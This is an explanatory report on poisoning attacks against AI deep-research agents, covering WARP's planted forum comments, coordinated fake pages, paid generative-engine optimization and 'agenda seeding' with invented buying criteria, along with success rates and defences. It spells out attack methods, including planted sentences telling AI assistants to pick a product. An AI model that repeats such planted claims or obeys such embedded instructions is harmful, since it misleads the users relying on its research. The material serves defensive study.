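The most reliable protection is for the agent to finish its web research and go offline before it opens the private documents, which also helps against attacks like ShadowLeak. According to Gurung and colleagues, this would work for the original DRBench tasks, because an agent can research the web and the private documents independently. It would not work for MosaicLeaks, where each kind of research needs answers from the other.

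Much of the analyst's question can be split this way. The agent can collect B's total capacity and usual delivery times from the web, then work out offline whether B can deliver 40,000 packs by March. This protects the number and the date only if the analyst keeps them out of her original request. She also has to start a new search if the memos raise further questions.

Having a person review queries before they go out still lets the agent follow up on the memos by itself, but it takes a lot of the reviewer's attention. Google estimates that a standard research task takes about 80 searches. A reviewer who approved queries one at a time would probably pass all three about the battery suppliers, since the leak is visible only when they are read together.

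Gurung and colleagues tested a filter that records names and other specific details from the private documents and deletes them from later web queries. With the untrained Qwen3-4B, it cut overall leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing the number of tasks solved. A stricter filter, which deleted all such details whatever their source, cut leakage to 3.8% but also lowered the share of tasks solved from 48.7% to 42.5%. The milder filter looks like the best option for a company that can't train its own model. Combined with the trained model, it cut leakage to 2.0%.

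The bicycle maker's memos mention supplier A, so the filter would delete A's name from web queries, and the agent could no longer research A. If the analyst adjusted the filter to allow the name, it would also let through the query about ending A's contract.

A company can also host its own search engine over a stored collection of web pages, so that no query leaves its network. It then has to gather the pages and keep them up to date. BrowseComp-Plus needed about 100,000 documents for a fixed set of questions, and a business with unpredictable questions would need far more. The collection would lack news of B's move to a new plant until somebody refreshed it. If the agent opened live pages to fill such gaps, the internet provider and the websites would again see its visits. A reasonable compromise is to store the sources the company uses regularly, such as the certifier's register and the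 trade magazines, and send only general queries to the public web.

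## WARP: editing forum pages that agents often read

Research agents often rely on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where strangers can add text. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested how much influence a stranger can gain by doing so. They released the study in May 2026 and later extended it.

Their attack, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), adds a sentence or two to a page that research agents already find often. The added text recommends something, as supplier C's planted comment in the riders' forum does, but contains no instructions. C only needs a thread that agents tend to find when anybody asks about bicycle batteries. It doesn't need to know that the analyst will ask about battery suppliers, or how she will word her question.

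### Why many searches lead to the same pages

The team asked five agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and cancelling an Xfinity internet contract. The questions within a topic were mostly rewordings of one another. Three of the agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, are open source, so the team could log every page their searches returned. The team counted a page as user-generated if it came from one of eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. A page was "recurring" if an agent found it for at least two questions on the same topic.

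| Agent | Pages found per question | User-generated share | Recurring user-generated pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 163 |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 54 |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 40 |

For a given page *u*, Zhang and colleagues define recurrence as a simple fraction:

*ρ*(*u*) = (questions for which the agent found *u*) / (questions in the topic)

One YouTube video comparing two vacuum cleaners reached the maximum of 1 because OmniThink found it for all 11 questions on that topic. Every agent had at least one recurring page in at least 10 of the 11 topics. Co-STORM and OmniThink had none for weight-loss supplements, where the team suspects that health authorities' websites crowd out the forums.

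An agent that runs dozens of searches often sees the same popular pages repeatedly, because its sub-queries concern one subject and usually go to one search engine, which ranks those pages near the top for all of them. More searching can even help an attacker. If a thread appeared in one search out of ten and the searches were independent, an agent that made 20 of them would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding the thread at least once. Searches on one topic are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of searches. The other pages would dilute the thread's influence but not remove it.

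Ordinary AI search also draws on a narrow set of sites. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten services. The share of citations that went to the 20 most-cited sites ranged from 20.5% (DeepSeek) to 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the top 25 sites received 16% of citations from Copilot and 28% to 32% from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. AI answers also tend to cite fewer pages than traditional search engines list, with averages of 4.3 and 10.3 in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025).

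Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users, not just careful editors, could publish on six to ten of each service's ten most-cited sites, so relying on a few sites is risky.

For the two commercial agents, the Cornell team could see only which pages the reports cited. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations by Gemini's agent (623 of 5,157) but 0.4% of those by OpenAI's (3 of 748). OpenAI's agent may avoid such pages, or it may read them without citing them. If it avoids them, then a developer can change how heavily an agent uses forums, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use is inherent in deep research.

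The percentages are only a rough guide to what an attacker could edit. They include YouTube, where a stranger can comment on a video but can't rewrite its description, and they leave out smaller forums such as Xfinity's.

### How the three agents choose what to use

STORM, developed at Stanford University and described in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), writes Wikipedia-style articles. It first looks at the contents of Wikipedia articles on related subjects to find different perspectives on the topic. For each perspective, it simulates a conversation between a writer who asks questions and an expert who searches the web to answer them. It then drafts an outline and writes each section from the sources that best match the section's headings.

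STORM's original design also filtered out untrustworthy websites, based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources. The Cornell team doesn't say whether the filter was on, but STORM found hundreds of Reddit pages in the team's tests. Experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed STORM's articles in 2024 noticed that bias on the internet carried over into them even with the filter.

Co-STORM turns the research into a round-table discussion that the user can join. In Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, the simulated experts tended to keep adding detail to the same point, so the designers added a moderator. It asks new questions based on material that the experts found but did not use, which it ranks by this score:

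*score* = cos(*i*, *t*)^*α* × (1 − cos(*i*, *q*))^(1−*α*)

Here *i*, *t* and *q* are the embeddings of the unused passage, the topic, and the question that led to the passage. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings, and *α*, set to 0.5, gives the two parts equal weight. A passage with a similarity of 0.8 to the topic and 0.3 to the question scores 0.75. If its similarity to the question were 0.9, it would score only 0.28. The moderator therefore favours material that is relevant to the topic but doesn't answer what anyone asked, such as the news that supplier B has moved to a new plant. The moderator could also bring up a planted comment that the experts had passed over.

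OmniThink, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, builds a tree of information (Xi, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It searches for the topic once, splits the results into subtopics, and searches for each of those. After every round, it distils what it has found into a pool of concepts, which guides the next round. To write a section, it compares the collected text with the section's headings. In the Cornell tests, it cut the text into pieces of about 1,000 characters and gave the writing model only the three pieces most similar to the headings.

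This last step is probably why OmniThink resisted the attack best. In STORM and Co-STORM, a planted sentence usually enters the model's context along with the rest of the search results, while in OmniThink it must be selected for one of three places in each section. But the selection is based on relevance, not credibility, so it gives little protection against a false claim that is on topic.

### A simulated attack

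Zhang and colleagues built software called GEOSTORM that sits between an agent and its search service. If a search returned a page the team had targeted, the software added the planted text to that result before the agent saw it. The team used real Google results but never changed a live page.

The planted text promoted invented products and places, so any report that named one must have taken it from that text. For example, the team added a recommendation for a fictional restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search result for a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM then described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited the thread.

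In the main test, the agents saw only search snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. They normally see only these for Reddit because the site blocks their simple page requests. A typical snippet had about 25 words, and the team added about 13. These are the results with one target page per topic:

| Agent | Found the page | Cited the page | Named the invented product | Named it, when the page was found |
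|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The overall rate of naming the product is the chance that an agent finds the page multiplied by the chance that it then names the product. For Co-STORM, this is 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%. Co-STORM was the most likely to repeat the planted claim after finding the page, but STORM repeated it in more reports overall because its wider searches found the page more often.

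News reports and later papers often quote a range of 38% to 51% for this attack. Zhang and colleagues describe it in their abstract as the share of reports that cite the planted content, and Luo and colleagues repeat this in their survey. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues instead describe it as the rate at which reports name the product once the agent has found the page. The results support the second description, since the range matches the last column of the table. Between 34% and 61% of all reports cited the page, and between 22% and 37% named the product.

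Planting the text on three pages per topic raised the overall naming rate to between 33% and 46%. Planting it across a whole section of a site, such as a subreddit (one of Reddit's forums), raised STORM's rate to 51%, but OmniThink's fell to 20%, even though it found at least one altered page in 86% of its runs.

The rates also varied by topic. Once the agents had found the page, they named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The team suspects that the model is less likely to accept claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so some of the variation must be chance. On the Xfinity topic, Co-STORM named the invented service in 41% of the relevant reports in the main test and in 72% in another test with planted text of about the same length.

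Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. The team chose its targets from pages the agents had found when researching the same questions, whereas a real attacker would have to predict which pages they would find. It also put the planted text directly into the search snippet, although on the real web a new comment appears there only if the search engine selects it. Zhang and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they always put the planted text last, but this argument is much stronger for a long thread than for a two-sentence snippet.

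### Whole threads and questions about supplements

A second test avoids the problem with snippets. The team gave the agents complete Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from an archive, and added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic:

| Agent | Found a page | Named the invented product | Named it, when a page was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 75.6% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
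| Co-STORM | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| OmniThink | 61.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. The rates in the last column were 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in the snippet test that also used three pages. So a long thread weakens the attack somewhat but doesn't stop it, even when the planted text comes last. These overall rates, from 18% to 31%, are probably the better guide to what an attacker could achieve against such agents.

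The team later tested Co-STORM on questions about supplements, where bad advice could injure someone. It collected 460 questions from Reddit, mostly about substances that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved, and checked whether Co-STORM would suggest a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM found the planted text for 99 questions and named the compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10%). It found the text less often than in the first study because the questions were more varied. When it found the text, it named the compound 46% of the time, close to the 51% in the main test.

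A report can name a compound without recommending it. In the team's published example, the report mentions that some users had switched to the invented compound and got better results. But a reader who is unhappy with a supplement might well act on that.

The team added this test after learning that companies were already targeting such forums. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these treatments were covertly posting there so that AI systems would pick up their claims.

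The moderators probably introduced the ban because of the spam itself, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a response to publicity about their work. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, which covers the study, already refers to the ban as the previous week's news. One moderator gave the outlet an example in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app, then added a link to the app after other people had replied. The moderator deleted the thread and believes the app's makers were behind it.

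### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms for Co-STORM and repeated all 176 questions. The agent did not search more to make up for the loss, so it found 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A judge model's average rating of the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

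The researchers conclude in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but a loss of 0.04 points is hardly noticeable. They argue that the ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes and can miss the loss of first-hand experience. They may be right, since the analyst's report could read just as well without the riders' complaints. But this is a reason to measure the loss another way, such as by asking people who know the subject which useful facts have disappeared. The evidence so far suggests that blocking these sites does little harm to reports on many questions. Blocking doesn't protect against false claims on a company's own website or on a forum missing from the list.

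A second approach is to check each search result before the agent uses it. The team calculated that having a language model check only the user-generated results would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every result would increase them by 33% to 61%. It did not measure how many planted texts such a check would catch.

It did test a filter that needs less compute, based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Such filters work against some older attacks, which use strings of odd words that no person would write. WARP's planted text was less surprising than ordinary forum posts, because a language model had written it in smooth prose. A filter that removed the most surprising texts would therefore have removed real users' comments and kept the planted ones. Removing the least surprising texts instead would also have worked poorly. Given one planted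 and one ordinary snippet, the best of three methods would have told them apart about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Finally, the paper looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. It compared each affected report with a clean one on the same question, and found them more alike than two clean reports on different questions within the same topic. This isn't surprising, since different questions should produce different reports, and a better comparison would be two clean reports on the same question. The result does show that the attack changes little besides the planted recommendation, so the rest of the report gives a reader no reason to be suspicious. Checking the citations doesn't help either, because the cited page contains the claim.

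The team did not test requiring at least two independent sources for each recommendation. Such a rule should stop a single planted comment, and it would have excluded Sol Azteca. An attacker could respond by planting the claim on several pages that seem to confirm one another, as the next section describes.

### What the study leaves open

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A current model might notice that a restaurant appears in only one comment, or search for it by name and find nothing. These checks would help less with a real product that has its own website and a few customers, which is what most advertisers would want to promote.

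Zhang and colleagues drew the 11 topics at random from a pool they had chosen because people often discuss those subjects on forums and somebody could profit from manipulating them. The rates therefore don't apply to research in general. An agent researching tax law or protein structures would probably find fewer forum pages. All the questions were in English, and the team did not track how the search results changed over time.

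It also did not test whether a planted comment would survive moderation. One editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia, and they went undetected for more than a decade. A busy subreddit might remove an advertisement within minutes, but a single sentence praising a restaurant looks much like what people normally post there.

The largest gap is that nobody has shown the attack working from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product. The Cornell team could not insert text into the search results that OpenAI's and Google's agents receive, because those searches run on the companies' own servers. Testing these agents would have meant posting false recommendations on the live web, where real people and other AI systems could have found them, and the team considered this unethical. Luo and colleagues found no such test of a commercial product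 in the 34 studies they reviewed. Gemini's frequent citations of user-generated pages suggest that its agent is exposed, but they don't show how often a planted comment would mislead it.

### Poisoned document stores

Researchers had been poisoning simpler systems for several years. The best-known example is PoisonedRAG, by Wei Zou and colleagues, which puts a small number of false passages into a RAG system's document store. Luo and colleagues explain that such an attack works only if the system retrieves the false passage for the question and the model bases its answer on it. WARP has to meet the same two conditions, which correspond to the two factors in the calculation for Co-STORM.

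However, work on document stores usually assumes that the attacker knows the question in advance and can add documents to the store. If the bicycle maker's memos are in a private folder, an outsider first has to get a document into it. On the web, anyone can publish, but the attacker doesn't know which queries the agent will write and can't control the search engine's ranking. WARP therefore uses pages that already rank well.

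The older work also produced defences, some with mathematical guarantees. RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers, so that a limited number of false passages cannot change the result. Luo and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only one round of retrieval, whereas deep research involves many. Separate answers are also harder to combine when the output is a twelve-page comparison of suppliers than when it is a name or a date.

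### A business, and tests on live AI services

Companies have a reason to try something like WARP, and many already pay for help with generative engine optimization. Luo and colleagues cite a finding from the first paper on the subject that rewriting a page could make it up to 40% more visible in AI answers. They also describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by manipulating the answers but all are worse off if everyone does it.

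Liu and colleagues at Fudan University surveyed 13 companies that sell GEO or related services. Entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most offered to monitor AI answers about a client and to write content, and some also offered to post that content on forums and news sites. Zhang and colleagues claim that Reddit is the most-cited site in AI answers, citing an analysis by Profound, one of the 13 companies. Profound benefits if clients believe this, but the Fudan team's data partly support it. Google's AI search and Grok cited Reddit most, while ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most.

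The Cornell team had decided against publishing false material on the live web, but the Fudan team did publish some. It used only harmless subjects, deleted its articles afterwards and reported the results to all ten AI services, which were ordinary AI search services, not deep-research agents. Within seven days, eight of the services had cited articles about a technical concept that the team had made up. In a second test with ten more invented subjects, 32% of the answers cited the team's articles and 29% repeated details planted in them.

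When the team's articles took a position in an existing online debate, only three services cited them. Even after a service started citing them, only 3.5% of its answers repeated the planted details, compared with 32% for the made-up concept. False claims therefore seem to spread most easily on subjects that hardly anyone has written about, which could include a new battery supplier.

Where the articles appeared mattered more than how many there were. In all five matched comparisons, the article on a site that the AI services often cited showed up in their answers first. A self-hosted blog received no citations within a week, even after 40 posts. This fits the idea behind WARP that a place on a popular site is worth more than a new page, although the Fudan team published new articles rather than editing existing ones.

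The team then paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the company had placed 13 posts on five Chinese websites. An hour later Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, cited one of them and repeated the made-up details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it is weak evidence of how often such services succeed.

Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, influenced AI answers using only his own website. He had heard that companies could do this with a single blog post, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. In early 2026 he tested this with an article about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, based on a contest that never took place. Both ChatGPT and Gemini accepted the claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, which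 adds that the article had no competition because almost nobody searches for the subject.

In a more serious case, cited by Zhang and colleagues, *Wired* reported in October 2025 that chatbots were repeating Russian propaganda from sources under sanctions. It is harder to tell how much forum material is planted. *Synthetic Sources?* classifies 61 of 520 Reddit pages cited by AI search services as very likely written by AI. Some of these may be covert advertising, but people also use AI to write honest posts.

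AI services may keep using planted posts for a while after moderators delete them. The Fudan team deleted its first set of articles after eleven days and kept asking the same questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the made-up concept on the last day.

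## Agenda seeding: an invented criterion that changes the conclusion

Deep-research agents make many searches, so they can check sources against each other, and several teams have tested how well this protects them. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues at Peking University tried an attack that cross-checking handles badly. They changed the standard the agent used to compare products, without changing the facts about the products.

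### One bad page among good ones

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, added one unreliable website to the real results of an agent's first search. Their 300 test cases cover misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful content and hidden instructions, with 60 cases of each. The users' questions were harmless, and later searches returned only real results, so the agent had a fair chance to discover that the site was wrong. (Another paper with the same name, *SafeSearch* by Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), is about users who make harmful requests.)

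The bad site misled GPT-4.1-mini in 90.5% of cases when the software searched once, using the user's exact words. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could make up to three searches, and to 57.4% in a simple deep-research agent based on a Google prototype. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also limited to three searches, was misled in 4.6% of cases.

The deep-research agent did better mainly because it searched more, while the ordinary search agent often stopped too early. When Dong and colleagues forced both kinds of agent to make nine searches, GPT-4.1-mini failed in 36.7% of cases as an ordinary search agent and in 46.2% as a deep-research agent.

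Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if its website had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the 90.5% is not the success rate of an average bad page. They also dated the false information after the models' training, so the models couldn't check it from memory.

Models often rely on misleading sources that they can identify when asked to check them. When Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini screen the search results, it caught 44% of the bad sites and cut the failures by about half, but a warning in the agent's own prompt helped very little. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between detection and use. Models with access to search identified all the test documents as misleading when that was their only task. Yet adding one such document to a research run raised the average rate of false conclusions from 0 to 54.7% across six open-source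 set-ups.

### Pages that back one another up

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. Several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* and test the same kind of deception under controlled conditions. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, has 72,039 real web pages and 770 false ones about invented brands. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions.

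The team made the false claims look better supported in three steps, while keeping the claims and the number of pages the same. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent that had come across an invented brand presented it favourably, averaged over the ten agents. Even "worth considering" counts as favourable.

| How the pages present the brand | Standard prompt | Prompt that warns of manipulation |
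|---|---|---|
| A bare claim, as in a personal post | 43% | 29% |
| A claim within a guide, ranking or review | 48% | 36% |
| A claim with ratings, certificates and reports | 51% | 39% |

Better packaging made the false claims more effective on average, but not for every agent. With the standard prompt, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 29.7% to 51.6%, while the rate for Kimi-K3 fell slightly, from 37.5% to 35.9%. The agents' ability to spot weak evidence declined more sharply, with a judge model's average score for it falling from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2. Bi and colleagues call the pattern a "corroboration trap" because apparent agreement between sources is what a careful agent looks for.

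The warning also made agents check more. The share of runs in which an agent searched for the brand and then opened a new page from an honest source rose from about 2% to 17%. In the published figures for the three levels combined, agents given the warning accepted a brand and then checked it in only 23 runs, and dropped it in 17 of those. The sample is small, but it suggests that agents seldom check and that checking works fairly well when they do. Bi and colleagues conclude instead that checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself, and Luo and colleagues repeat this.

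### Planted pages that steer the research

An attacker can also exploit the loop from evidence to planning. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote five false documents for each of 25 research questions. Each document supported one step of a misleading account, so an agent that found several seemed to have independent sources for the same conclusion. They tested GPT Researcher, the open-source agent from the network study described earlier. The agent would read the planted documents only if they outranked real search results.

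Pan and colleagues measured the damage as a weighted share of the claims in the final report:

*damage* = (total weight of claims that match the planted documents) / (total weight of all claims)

The team chose the weights itself, giving 4 to a checkable fact and 8 to a claim that frames the whole subject. By this measure, the five documents accounted for 26.4% of the average report.

To find out where the damage came from, the team took lists of sub-questions from earlier runs and reused them with different numbers of planted documents:

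| Source of the sub-questions | One planted document | Five planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| A run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

When the agent used the sub-questions from the lightly poisoned run, adding four more false documents made no difference, presumably because it seldom searched for anything that would retrieve them. The sub-questions from the heavily poisoned run did more harm even when only one false document was available. This is good evidence that planted text can do much of its damage by changing what the agent searches for.

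Questions that compared methods were least affected, at 14.2%, versus 35.1% for forecasts of trends. The analyst's question about battery suppliers is also a comparison, which may make it safer, but the answer depends on its criteria, and an attacker can try to add one.

### The Peking University experiment

Luo and colleagues call their attack agenda seeding. They tested it in 20 product categories, including robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes. For each category they invented five products and scored them on four ordinary buying criteria. One product led on three of the four and was the correct choice. The attacker's product was the third best.

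A language model used these scores to write 18 ordinary web pages per category, such as reviews, forum threads and buying guides. The team also made a thinly covered version of each topic by keeping only six of the pages. The agent searched in three rounds, starting with three queries, then reading the results, taking notes and writing follow-up queries. It then wrote a short report that ranked the products and named a top pick. The team ran the agent on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, for a total of 3,520 runs including the tests of defences.

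Each attack added three pages, each on a new site. In plain promotion, the pages claimed that the attacker's product was the best. A second version added one sentence to each page telling AI assistants to choose it. In agenda seeding, one page was a buying guide that agreed with the other sources about the best products but also introduced an invented measure, which it described as important and often overlooked. The other two pages covered that measure and reported that the attacker's product ranked first on it. None of the three pages called the product the best overall or gave the agent any instruction.

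| Attack | Attacker's product chosen, well-covered topics | Attacker's product chosen, thinly covered topics | Correct product chosen, well-covered topics | Correct product chosen, thinly covered topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

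Each figure is based on 100 runs. Promotion with an instruction did not differ significantly from no attack, so the difference between 5% and 1% is probably due to chance. The effect of the invented criterion is far too large to be due to chance.

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in at least 98% of reports, but almost always chose another product. A citation is therefore weak evidence that a page changed the conclusion.

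Plain promotion did much better in the WARP study, where 22% to 37% of reports named an invented product. But WARP counted any report that named the product, whereas this test required the report to rank it first. Several other pages in this test also compared the product with better ones, while in WARP no other page mentioned it.

### Why the other sources don't outvote a criterion

Suppose supplier C invents a "pack harmony index" for bicycle batteries. If C only claimed to be the best supplier, the agent would find a trade magazine, a certifier and a riders' forum that favour supplier B, and it would side with the majority.

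No magazine has written that the index is unimportant, because nobody outside C's marketing department has heard of it. When the agent searches for scores on the index, it finds only C's pages, which all agree. The honest sources are still right about price, delivery and safety, but they don't cover the index.

How much this matters depends on the weight the agent gives the index. Say that B averages 8 out of 10 on the ordinary criteria and C averages 6, while C's pages give C 9.5 on the index and B only 4. If the index has a share *w* of the total weight, C's lead over B is:

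*lead* = *w* × (9.5 − 4) − (1 − *w*) × (8 − 6) = 7.5*w* − 2

C wins if *w* is greater than about 0.27. If an agent adds the index to four ordinary criteria and weights all five equally, *w* is 0.2 and B still wins. C wins only if the agent believes that the index matters more than the usual specifications, which is what the guide in the experiment claimed about its invented measure.

This helps explain the gap between mentioning the criterion and obeying it. At least 96% of the reports in the agenda-seeding runs mentioned the invented measure, but only 16% or 28% chose the attacker's product. The three models differed widely at this last step:

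| Model | Attacker's product chosen, well-covered topics | Attacker's product chosen, thinly covered topics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

DeepSeek mentioned the measure in every report but seldom let it affect the ranking. The attacker's product reached its top two in only 7.5% of runs, compared with 35.0% for Kimi and 48.8% for Qwen. All three models resisted plain promotion about equally well, so Luo and colleagues infer that recognising an advertisement and judging whether a criterion deserves any weight are separate abilities. They don't establish why DeepSeek was better at judging criteria. Kimi, the most expensive model to run, did much worse than DeepSeek.

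### How much depends on the follow-up searches

In one published run about portable power stations, the agent read the guide in the first round and searched for its "Transient Load Stability Index" in the second. It then ranked the attacker's product first, although that product led on none of the four ordinary criteria. Agents searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs on well-covered topics and 88% of runs on topics with little coverage.

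However, they often didn't need to. On thinly covered topics, 82% of runs found pages about the measure in the first round, before the agent had written any follow-up queries. On well-covered topics, 40% did.

Luo and colleagues also ran Qwen and DeepSeek with a single round of search on the well-covered topics. The attacker's product came first in 5 of 80 runs (6.2%) instead of 10 (12.5%). Removing the guide and leaving only the pages about the measure also lowered the rate, from 12.5% to 10.0% on well-covered topics and from 27.5% to 18.8% on thinly covered ones. None of these differences is statistically significant. The results suggest that follow-up searches help the attack but aren't essential, and that the attacker mainly needs the agent to come across the criterion somehow, although the team presents agenda seeding as an attack on planning.

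### Four defences

The team tested each defence with Qwen and DeepSeek on both kinds of topic, for 160 runs per figure:

| Defence | Attacker's product chosen | Correct product chosen under attack | Correct product chosen without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Detecting instructions | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Keeping queries near the question | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
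| Prompting the agent to verify | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Tagging ideas from a single source | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

**Detecting instructions.** A model checked each new page for instructions aimed at an AI system. It caught every page with a planted instruction and blocked no legitimate pages. It had no effect on agenda seeding, which contains no instructions, and it made each run use about 69% more tokens.

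**Keeping queries near the question.** The software compared the meaning of each follow-up query with that of the user's question and dropped the least similar queries. This reduced the share of runs that searched for the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the attacker's product won just as often. The filter dropped only 39.2% of the queries about the invented measure, because it is reasonable to ask about a quality measure when choosing a power station. It also dropped 9.1% of the follow-up queries in normal runs. A stricter threshold would have blocked more of both kinds of query.

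The idea came from Pan and colleagues, whose version instead repeats the user's original question in the prompt whenever the agent writes new sub-questions, and drops nothing. On ten questions, it cut the damage from the planted documents from 38.5% to 18.3%. It also raised the reports' score on RACE, the scoring method DeepResearch Bench uses, from 0.50 to 0.62. The score of exactly 0.50 suggests that the undefended reports served as the reference. If so, the judge rated the defended reports 1.6 times as highly, a surprisingly large gain for a change of prompt. Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could get around the defence by writing documents that stay close to the user's question. An invented criterion is naturally close to the question, so their version might not stop agenda seeding either, but Luo and colleagues did not test it.

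One defence was a prompt that told the agent to cross-check its sources and distrust measures that only a few of them reported. It was the only defence that greatly reduced the attack's success rate. In a separate test of 20 runs with Kimi, the rate fell from 30% to 0%.

The prompt had a serious drawback, because it made the agent treat everything as suspect. The agent refused to name a top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. Even under attack, it chose the correct product less often than without the prompt. A company that used this prompt would lose good answers on every kind of research and benefit only when somebody had planted a false criterion, though for an analyst about to sign a large contract, no recommendation may be better than a wrong one.

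A more structured check might have fewer drawbacks. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers who rewrite a page to promote a flawed product. Asking the model to demand clear support for claims reduced how often the product reached the top three by up to 15.1 percentage points. Making it set out the supporting and conflicting evidence for each important claim before ranking reduced this by up to 39.2 points. With both methods, the rate remained higher than it was without manipulation. The second method depends on finding evidence that conflicts with the seller's claim, and there may be none for an invented criterion.

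Luo and colleagues' own defence tags the pages an agent finds by searching for a named idea that only one site has mentioned. The agent may use those pages but must not base its conclusion on them alone. The reasoning is sound, because every page found by searching for C's index will mention the index, whether or not anyone else thinks it matters.

Tagging prevented 8 of the 32 wrong choices and caused no new ones. Its effect was limited because it came into play in only 21.2% of the attacked runs. Tagging reduced the attacker's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5% when the team placed the invented measure in guides on two sites instead of one. Counting sites is a weak test of independence, since one person can own several. Luo and colleagues suggest looking at links between publishers, the history of each page, and when an idea first appeared.

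The rule may do more harm in real research than it did in the experiment. A single magazine article reported that B had moved production, which led the agent to look for the new plant in the certifier's register. If the plant had a distinctive name, the software would tag the register entry, and the agent could not let that entry decide the matter, even though an official register is just the kind of source that should. None of the test topics depended on a discovery like this, so tagging appeared harmless.

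Luo and colleagues did not test whether involving the user would help. An agent could rank the suppliers by the criteria the analyst asked about, then list any new criterion separately and name who proposed it. The analyst would then see that supplier C leads only on an index from C's own pages. This would keep useful discoveries in the report without letting them change its recommendation unnoticed, although she would still have to judge whether the new criterion mattered.

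### How far the results apply

Luo and colleagues say their experiment shows that the attack is feasible, but not how often it would succeed on real products. Several features of the design probably inflate the success rates.

The three planted pages made up a seventh of the pages about a well-covered product category and a third of those about a thinly covered one. The search tool used BM25, the word-matching method from BrowseComp-Plus, and ignored site reputation. Agents read at least one of the planted pages in 99% to 100% of runs. On the real web, three pages on unknown sites might never reach the agent. The experiment therefore measures what happens after an agent finds the planted text. WARP was designed to solve the earlier problem of getting the agent to find it.

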